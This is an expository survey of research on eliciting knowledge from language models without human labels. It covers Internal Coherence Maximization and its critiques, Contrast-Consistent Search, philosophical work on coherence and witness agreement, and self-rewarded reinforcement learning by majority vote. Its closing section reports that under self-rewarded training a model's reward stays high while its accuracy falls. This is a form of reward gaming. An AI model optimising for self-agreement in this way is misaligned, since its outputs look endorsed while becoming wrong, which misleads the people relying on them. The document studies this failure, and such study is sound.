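To test whether base models tolerate bad labels so well that almost any reasonably accurate set would do, the researchers flipped some gold labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. In prompts, ICM's labels always did substantially better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on four other datasets, mostly about opinions and values, and matched the accuracy of the two label sets to within half a percentage point. ICM's labels did better on all four, by roughly eight points on two collections of survey questions. On one of those collections, the labels with random errors worked no better than giving the model no examples.

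So the pattern of errors matters. Scattered errors obscure the rule a model has to infer from the examples, while ICM's errors are ones the model would tend to make anyway. Neither comparison included labels that were coherent but followed the wrong rule, which would be the informative test of the concern that a model is agreeing with itself.

When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps could correct them. Removing the consistency rule also moderately lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, the search without it almost always ended with the same label on every item.

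The researchers also tested ICM on the private preference for poems that mention the sun, where it ought to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing. This failure could be hard to spot without gold labels, because a labelling based on rhyme or imagery might be perfectly coherent, and its score would not show that somebody had wanted something else.

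### Much simpler methods do nearly as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its gains. It measured each method by how much of a gap in accuracy it closed. For prompting, the gap is between a base model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. For fine-tuning, it is between the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and its accuracy after fine-tuning on gold labels.

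Their simplest method puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, because even wrongly labelled examples show a base model the kind of task and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example performed within a point of correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

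Bootstrapping works slightly better. The model labels some items, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and this repeats for a couple of rounds. Combined with the rule against contradictions, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap for prompting and 91% to 99% for fine-tuning, without computing mutual predictability. It also needs much less compute. ICM has to run the model over every labelled item each time it considers a change, so its compute grows with the square of the number of items. ICM took hours to label 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

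*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* called mutual predictability the most important term. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote that paper and its follow-up, later added a note to the first paper's forum version saying the follow-up work had left him "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". A commenter who was replicating the work wrote there that the consistency rule and the words that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", seemed to matter much more.

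This is compatible with the finding that coherent labels work better than equally accurate scattered ones. In bootstrapping, each new label depends on earlier ones, so the labels tend to become coherent even though the method doesn't measure coherence. Coherent labels do seem to help, but ICM's compute-intensive search seems mostly unnecessary for getting them, at least on these datasets.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM itself with the published code, and checked their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 items. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They would have needed gold labels to know when to stop at the peak. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. One of the original researchers had reproduced the results independently, so most likely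 either the method works but is fragile, or the public code differs from what the original researchers ran.

They found other problems that make the published gains look larger than they should:

- **The baseline prompt.** It ended in a stray space, which makes a Llama model expect a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy a little with no examples and by more with randomly labelled ones.
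- **The gender task.** The base model with no examples scored about 75% in their runs, not the roughly 65% in the original, and gold labels raised that only to about 78%. There was much less hidden ability to bring out than the original numbers suggested.
- **TruthfulQA.** The consistency rule used the gold labels.

The TruthfulQA problem is the most serious. The paper describes the rule as saying that two different answers cannot both be true. In practice, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule grouped the answers to a question by their gold labels and required every answer in a group to get the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are in the same group, so the rule requires all four to be true or all four to be false. They can't all be true, so the model can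 label them correctly without knowing anything about the size of cities. The researchers had removed the labels from the file to prevent this kind of leak, but the rule still revealed which answers shared a label. The leak cannot explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when they dropped the rule, but the 90.9% was not achieved without outside answers.

The most important limit Shrivastava and colleagues found is that self-made labels fell behind gold labels on larger training sets. With about 2,000 training items, the two performed nearly equally well. With about 30,000, gold labels gave around ten more points of accuracy, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55% within a pass or two through the data. Using one fixed set of labels prevented that fall but didn't produce the extra gain. They did not test ICM at this scale. Their explanation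 is that a large set of gold labels teaches the model something new, while a small set mainly shows it how to use what it already knows. If so, matching gold labels at 2,000 items is a modest achievement, because gold labels add little knowledge at that size either.

### Where the supervision comes from

If nobody supplies answers, it is a little mysterious that accuracy rises at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision is already in the base model, which learned from an enormous amount of human text which sets of answers tend to go together. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one at a time:

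$$\log_2 p(a_1)+\log_2 p(a_2\mid a_1)+\log_2 p(a_3\mid a_1,a_2)+\dots$$

Their theorem covers a mixed case, with $N$ gold labels and many unlabelled questions. It recommends choosing the set of answers that has the highest accuracy on the gold labels after subtracting a penalty:

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the whole set under the model, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The penalty is larger for sets with lower $P$. Qiu and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee on accuracy is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available match.

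The guarantee from this formula depends heavily on the number of gold labels. For a set of answers with probability $2^{-100}$ and a 5% risk, the penalty with 1,000 gold labels is 0.32, so a set that fits them perfectly is guaranteed to be at least 68% accurate. With 100 gold labels, the penalty is above 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. For the case with no gold labels, which ICM was built for, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture instead of a theorem.

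ICM's score also differs from theirs because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. This can lose information, since each label may be perfectly predictable from the others even when the whole set is improbable. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that two statements are both true and a 5% probability that both are false. Given either label, it predicts the other with certainty. Both labellings therefore get a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible score, even though one is far more probable than the other. Real models' predictions are less clear-cut, and the wording of the task influences every prediction, which probably helps ICM settle on the right labelling.

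On either score, the method should work where the training text supports the truth and fail where the text is coherent and wrong.

### Moral judgements and group opinions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to questions where even the gold labels are disputable. It used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct, ICM's labels matched the recorded verdict at least 81% of the time for every model. ICM did better than the chat versions of the same models and about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

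Results on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, varied more. On common-sense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Low salience might also explain them, since the two experiences are often similarly pleasant (a little brother giggles at hide-and-seek, or he gets tired enough to nap) and the model may not clearly represent which one people prefer.

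They also report that ICM cut social bias errors to 4.1%, from 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models. This is their weakest result. The test measures how consistently a model affirms 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right, so a model that answered True to everything would apparently get a perfect score. Mutual predictability is known to encourage this shortcut of giving every item the same label.

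The gold labels in Norm Bank and ETHICS record crowdworkers' opinions, and ETHICS excludes items on which the workers disagreed. High accuracy therefore means that base models can reproduce widely shared moral opinions without human labels for the task. This is useful to anyone who wants a model to follow ordinary norms, but it is no evidence that the model could improve on them. Alizadeh and colleagues say that human oversight remains essential.

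ICM can also recover the opinions of particular groups. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a thesis from George Washington University, used it to make example answers for different groups in OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. With those examples in the prompt, a model predicted the groups' answers with 81.93% accuracy, compared with 81.03% when the examples were real answers. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* reports that models asked about the two options of a survey question separately contradicted themselves less often when given ICM's examples than when given real ones. Reproducing a group's opinions is the goal in predicting surveys, but the same procedure can build a coherent set of labels around what a group believes whether or not the group is right.

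### What people still supplied

People wrote the task description, which probably affects the labels more than its length suggests. In the example about honesty, the word "harmless" distinguishes the right labelling from the one with every label reversed. People also wrote the consistency rules, without which Alpaca fails completely, and one rule used on TruthfulQA brought in the gold labels. People chose the examples too, so that each gender pair had one man and one woman, and the GSM8K test set used by Shrivastava and colleagues had one right and one wrong solution to each problem. A real collection of unsolved problems might contain only wrong answers or only right ones, and nobody would know which.

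Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that ICM does not remove the need for human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for a model's behaviour), because ICM alone gives people limited control over what the model learns. They suggest having people write the principles and using ICM to label which replies follow them. People would then have to check that the model had understood the principles as intended, which still takes judgement but is much less work than labelling every reply.

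### Whether matching benchmark labels shows superhuman elicitation

Benchmarks have gold labels because somebody could find the answers. A schoolchild could solve the problems in GSM8K, and the labels in Alpaca are human opinions. Matching gold labels on these benchmarks shows that a base model already had the ability and that self-made labels could bring it out. This is indirect evidence about questions that no available person can answer, and it depends on the model treating those questions the same way as easy ones.

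Two of the tests come closer. In the gender task, the bloggers supplied the true answers, which the annotators could not see. The model therefore recovered facts the annotators did not know, although it already had most of this ability with a clean prompt. TruthfulQA uses questions on which a popular belief conflicts with the truth, and ICM mostly chose the truth, even without the leaky rule. But people have already corrected these misconceptions in print, and a base model's training text probably includes the corrections. It would not include corrections of a mistake that all the experts share.

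Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some mistaken human beliefs are both consistent and salient. A proper test needs questions on which the model knows the truth, people hold a coherent but mistaken view that the model also knows well, and the researchers have the correct answer from another source. Canavan and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, built datasets with competing concepts of this kind, and the methods they tried did much worse on them.

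## Does consistency pick out the truth?

Many false labellings of a set of questions are as consistent as the true one, so a method that selects labels for consistency needs some other basis for favouring the true ones. For at least one measure of consistency, every possible labelling can provably get a perfect score.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

That measure comes from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the older probe method that Internal Coherence Maximization outperformed. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read what a model knows from its activations, even when its written answers are false. They argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The method has four steps:

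1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the probe would mostly pick up which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true.

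If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises hedging, which makes the loss 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

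Across ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for models that favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A CCS probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that models may represent truth in a similar way across tasks.

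The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have known more than its answers showed, but the drop may only have come from an unfamiliar kind of prompt, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models and starting with correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

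A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well as CCS. PCA finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the model's activations for the two statements, split the questions along that direction, and got 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is salient in these models. If so, CCS may succeed mainly because truth is easy to find in this data, and the consistency loss may contribute little.

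### Every labelling can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no preference for truth. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter "z". Let the probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The two terms of the loss are then

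$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=(h-h)^2=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min(h,\,1-h)^2=0.$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is exactly $h$. Twenty questions have $2^{20}$ possible labellings, about a million, and all of them have zero loss because the loss compares each question only with its own negation.

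Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second version for ordinary probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a pair of statements. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, and each pair contains a number 0.1 away from 0 or 1. If the second term of the loss is corrected to treat confidence near 0 and near 1 alike, the loss is 0.02 for both pairs. Reversing the answers on chosen pairs can therefore turn any probe into one with the same loss and any labelling one likes.

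The proofs show that these probes exist, but training might never find them. A linear probe cannot express every property, and training tends to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Truth may often be most prominent, which would explain the good results on ordinary datasets. Still, the proofs undermine the original argument for CCS, that consistency itself would lead to the truth.

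### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice by adding distractions to datasets from the original work. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) from 50 random starting points each. Their largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

They first added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. On Chinchilla, all three methods had separated positive reviews from negative ones well, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A probe trained on gold labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer. The effect depended on the data, though. When the task was to classify texts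 by topic, the extra words made little difference to PCA and k-means.

The second experiment was more realistic than adding "Banana" to the end of every other item, because real datasets often contain people's opinions. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review was actually positive. The researchers had to state Alice's view about five times to get a similar effect in a model trained to follow instructions.

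This result does not prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Their third experiment removes that shortcut. Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question, but the prompt describes her as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong topic when a text is about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and the instruction-trained model was accurate throughout. So CCS probes can match a character's implied opinion instead of the right answer, but they did so much less reliably than when the opinion was stated outright.

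The wording of the prompt affected accuracy even without a distraction. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. A prompt can change whether the model works out the answer at all, which Burns and colleagues had listed as a condition for CCS to work. Farquhar and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that such details should be irrelevant to a method that detects knowledge. However, a developer without gold labels still can't tell which prompt is best.

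Finally, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. PCA does not use consistency between a statement and its negation, so this is evidence that the consistency loss contributed little to CCS's results.

### When witnesses agree

Long before language models existed, philosophers had the same argument about coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by fitting together with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a fact about the beliefs alone, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. Farquhar and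 colleagues' proof is an extreme case of the second objection.

Yet people rightly trust agreement in everyday life. The standard example, which the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946, is of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are so many possible false stories that the witnesses would be unlikely to agree on one by chance. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* similarly argues that if witnesses who all accuse the same man were lying, their agreement would be surprising.

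Suppose there are ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, and two witnesses who each name the culprit 30% of the time. A mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects. The chance that both name the culprit is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, and the chance that both name the same innocent person is $9\times(0.7/9)^2\approx0.054$. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

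$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.054}\approx 62\%.$$

A third independent witness who names the same person raises the chance that they are right to 86%. But if the second witness only copies the first, they agree whether or not the first is right, and the chance stays at 30%.

Agreement between independent witnesses supports their reports only if each report already has some credibility. Suppose each witness draws a name from a hat and is right 10% of the time. When two of them draw the same name, the chance that they are right is still 10%. Lewis held that coherence could strengthen only reports that already had some credibility. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent witnesses did not need any. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, provided that nothing links the reports except the fact they are about. Defenders of BonJour have since questioned whether that is the right definition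 of independence, or whether probability theory suits coherentism at all.

Agreement can be a bad sign when errors share a cause. Suppose one of the innocent suspects looks like the culprit, and every mistaken witness names this lookalike. The two witnesses never speak to each other, and each is still right 30% of the time. But the chance that both name the lookalike is now $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, so when they agree, they are right with probability $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or about 16%. Investigators who did not know about the lookalike would become more confident when two separate witnesses agreed.

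A model's labels for a set of questions all come from one network trained on one body of text, so their errors are likely to have common causes. But the labels usually start with some credibility, because the network learned from text that is often right. Qiu and colleagues make a related comparison with reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the result of revising one's principles and judgements until they no longer conflict. Philosophers have debated whether beliefs in such a system may support each other in both directions, since that risks circularity. ICM's mutual predictability allows labels to support each other in this way.

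Philosophers then asked whether a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true than a less coherent one. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their point with an example. One person reports that Tweety is a bird, and another that Tweety cannot fly. These reports fit badly together. A third person's report that Tweety is a penguin reconciles them, so the set becomes more coherent. But it now has three claims that could be false instead of two, so the chance that all of them are true seems lower.

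Luc Bovens and Olsson found a gap in this argument. The third report is also evidence, and it can make the first two more believable. If we calculate the probabilities given that people made these reports, the larger set can be more probable than the smaller one.

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann later showed in 2003, and Olsson in 2005 by another route, that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. This holds even if the sources are independent, each has some credibility, and other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable and the other when they are more reliable. A coherence measure ranks the sets without taking the sources' reliability into account, so its ranking will be wrong at some level of reliability.

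The theorems are about reports from witnesses and don't transfer directly to a score like ICM's, but the same difficulty seems to apply. How much a developer should trust coherent labels depends on how reliable the model is on the questions it labels, and nobody can measure that reliability when the questions are beyond human judges.

The results don't rule out that coherence is useful. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the measures of coherence that philosophers have proposed. Incoherence is also a good reason to revise beliefs, because contradictory claims cannot all be true. ICM uses coherence in this more modest way when it repairs contradictory labels.

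### Datasets where truth has competition

The usual test datasets have no concept more salient than truth. They also tend to have about as many true items as false ones, and every item has an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these features.

| Challenge | Items | What could mislead a method |
|---|---|---|
| Salient concepts other than truth | Pairs of solutions to GSM8K maths problems, one right and one wrong | A professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a change of tense, favouring one solution at random |
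| | LIAR, a set of political statements checked by journalists | Whether the statement is left-wing |
| | Civil Comments, a set of readers' comments on news sites | A competing trait, such as toxicity when the question is about sexual explicitness |
| Imbalanced training data | GSM8K solutions, from none correct to all correct | Few or no examples of one kind |
| | Sequences of computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% of them safe | Few or no malicious examples |
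| Impossible questions | GSM8K solutions mixed with liberal and conservative opinions | Items with no objectively correct answer |

The researchers used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which judged each item without writing out any reasoning. Some methods only prompted the model, giving it no examples, randomly labelled examples, or examples it had labelled by bootstrapping. Others trained a probe with CCS or PCA. Another trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, the researchers also ran prompts and probes with gold labels. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

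In the maths test, the misleading sentence was "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number that matched one of the two solutions. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense made a difference of less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how salient the distraction is to the model.

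Trusting a professor makes sense when professors are usually right, but the professor in this dataset was right half the time. A method with access to the whole dataset could in principle have found that the professor's opinions were useless. Most methods gave them weight anyway, because they had only the model's own sense of what goes together.

The methods failed more clearly on the political statements. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly labelled statements by political leaning, as intended. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from every method tested except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than correctness. Lack of knowledge may explain part of this, because a small model can infer a statement's politics from its tone but needs the facts to check it. That would explain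 poor accuracy, but not why the labels matched political leaning instead.

The result was similar for the comments. With a prompt about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. So naming a concept in the prompt, which seemed to matter a lot in work on ICM, does not reliably make a model use that concept.

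**Imbalanced data.** Developers who look for rare faults will mostly have examples without any. This imbalance should break CCS and PCA. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every statement that ends in "True" is false and every statement that ends in "False" is true. Subtracting the average for each ending should therefore remove both the difference between the two words and the difference between true and false. Yet when every solution was wrong, both methods did about as well as on balanced data, or better, which surprised the researchers. When every solution was correct, they did significantly worse, as expected.

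On the command sequences, the score was the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use this imbalanced data, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one, where 0.75 was possible with balanced data.

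According to a later summary of the work, the unsupervised methods performed poorly even on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to salient features such as length, so imbalance is only part of the problem.

**Impossible questions.** A good method would give high scores to correct maths solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to political opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the overall variation in scores that came from variation among the maths items:

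$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for maths, $P$ is the set of scores for political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose half the maths solutions are correct and score 1, and the other half are incorrect and score −1. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If half the opinions score 1 and half score −1, it is 50%, because the method separates the opinions as strongly as it separates correct from incorrect solutions.

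Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, scoring above 0.8 on the measure used for the command sequences. But every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the liberal answers correct. Some other methods learned to tell maths from politics, which divides the data consistently but doesn't identify the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic. The mix also made that mistake easier. The bootstrapping result is more worrying, because a reader who shared the model's politics might not notice anything wrong with labels that treat opinions as facts.

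All of these tests used fairly small models that answered immediately. In a stronger model that reasons before it answers, truth might be more salient than a professor's opinion. But such a model might also represent other people's beliefs better, which is why Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist.

### Ways to rule out the wrong concept

Mutual predictability answers part of the objection. Unlike the CCS loss, it compares labels across questions, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes it as encouraging all the labels to reflect a single concept. Suppose somebody labels 100 questions by flipping a coin. No label can be predicted from the other 99, so a model that gives each label a 50% probability gets a total score of about −69. If the model gives each true label a 90% probability, the true labels score about −11. Nearly all of the $2^{100}$ possible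 labellings therefore score far worse than the true one, although CCS could not distinguish them.

The remaining labellings follow some pattern the model knows, and these are also the most likely to mislead people. If the labels record a professor's opinion and the model gives each one a 95% probability, that labelling scores about −5, which is higher than the true labelling. Whether this happens depends on the model and the questions, as it did for the private preference about poems.

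Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few concepts will behave like truth. They attribute this hope to Burns; if it held, people could examine each concept and pick the right one. They argue that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of a great many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as many superstitions.

Stricter consistency rules would not rule out people's beliefs, because those are often consistent too. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest using statements joined by "and" to work out which of a probe's two groups is the true one. A true claim joined to a false one makes a false statement, so whichever group contains the joined statement should be the false group. But a party's supporters who accept one claim and reject another will also reject the two joined together, so their beliefs pass the test as easily as the truth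 does.

Even a model with accurate probabilities can lose accuracy by choosing the most coherent answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model predicts which sauces somebody has on burgers and fries. It assigns a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both. Otherwise the person has mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with a 17.5% chance for each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, but for each food taken separately, mayonnaise has a 30% chance and each alternative has 35%. Choosing mayonnaise for both gets an average of 0.6 answers right out of two, while choosing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7. The most coherent answers have the best chance of all being right, but they don't necessarily get the most answers right on average.

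Another approach is to remove the distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most salient feature left after the usual normalisation may not be knowledge. Its method groups the pairs of activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that whatever separates the clusters has less influence on the probe. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

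They put more hope in ensembles, which combine many probes in case the most salient concept is the wrong one. Each ensemble used 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from successive PCA directions. One way of combining them was by consensus, adding probes one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the items. This assumes that the probes lean towards truth on the whole, much as majority voting assumes that most voters are right. Ensembles of PCA probes were not misled by politics in LIAR, but they still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness, so nobody could have known beforehand which result to expect.

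The remaining option is to use some correct labels from easier questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They also tried weighting each probe in an ensemble by how well it did on the easy questions. Both approaches sometimes improved on the older methods, but neither was reliable across the three challenges.

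Part of the difficulty may be the choice of easy questions. Labels can rule out a wrong concept only if it disagrees with the truth somewhere in the labelled data. The easy data here consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger, and professors and political parties all agree on those. A probe could learn to predict expert opinion from such data and still label every example correctly. Questions where people can check the answer and a respected source got it wrong would be more useful.

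## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Internal Coherence Maximization chooses a set of labels and then trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model directly for agreeing with itself, with agreement measured again after every update. Each update therefore changes both the model and the labels for the next update. On mathematics problems, accuracy can at first rise about as fast as with gold labels. If training continues long enough on a large set of questions, accuracy usually falls while the reward stays high.

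### Voting on the answer

In the spring of 2025, two groups published nearly the same method. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called it test-time reinforcement learning, because they trained each model on the questions of the test itself, without the answers. Shafayat and colleagues called it Self-Rewarded Training and mostly used separate training questions. The steps are:

1. Take a small batch of questions.
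2. Sample many solutions to each one from the current model. Shafayat's group used 32. Zuo's group sampled 64 for the vote and trained on 32 of them.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
4. Give each solution $y$ the reward

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its final answer is the most frequent one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

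5. Update the model to make the rewarded solutions more likely, and return to step 1 with the updated model.

The update depends on how each solution's reward compares with the average for the same question. Suppose that, out of ten solutions, five end in 12, three in 15 and two in 9. Those ending in 12, the most common answer, each get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.5. Training makes the solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all ten solutions ended in 12, every reward would equal the average, and the question would no longer change the model.

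Zuo and colleagues tested the method on school competition problems (AIME 2024 and AMC), a broader set of 500 maths problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training for three of their models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
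| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved almost as much as when the researchers trained it on the correct answers to the test. It also improved on tests it had not trained on. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, though, so the model's 27-point gain there means about eight more correct answers.

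Gains were larger on easy questions than on hard ones. When Zuo's group trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. The average solution on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model was specialised for maths, so it probably already knew the mathematics needed for the easiest problems, even though it initially failed three-quarters of them. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish with a short, readable answer. The researchers conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about the task.

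Voting also requires final answers that a program can compare, which is difficult for code because two programs can look different and do the same thing. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) runs the candidate programs on test inputs that the model wrote and compares their outputs. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses a similar reward, the share of inputs on which a program's output is the most common one. A wrong program can still score highly if many candidates share its bug or if no test input exposes it.

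### Rewarding confidence

Other methods do without the vote and reward the model for being sure of what it writes. One reward is the average log-probability that the model gave to the $T$ tokens of its own solution:

$$r_{\text{confidence}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t).$$

Another is based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens $v$ that could come next:

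$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

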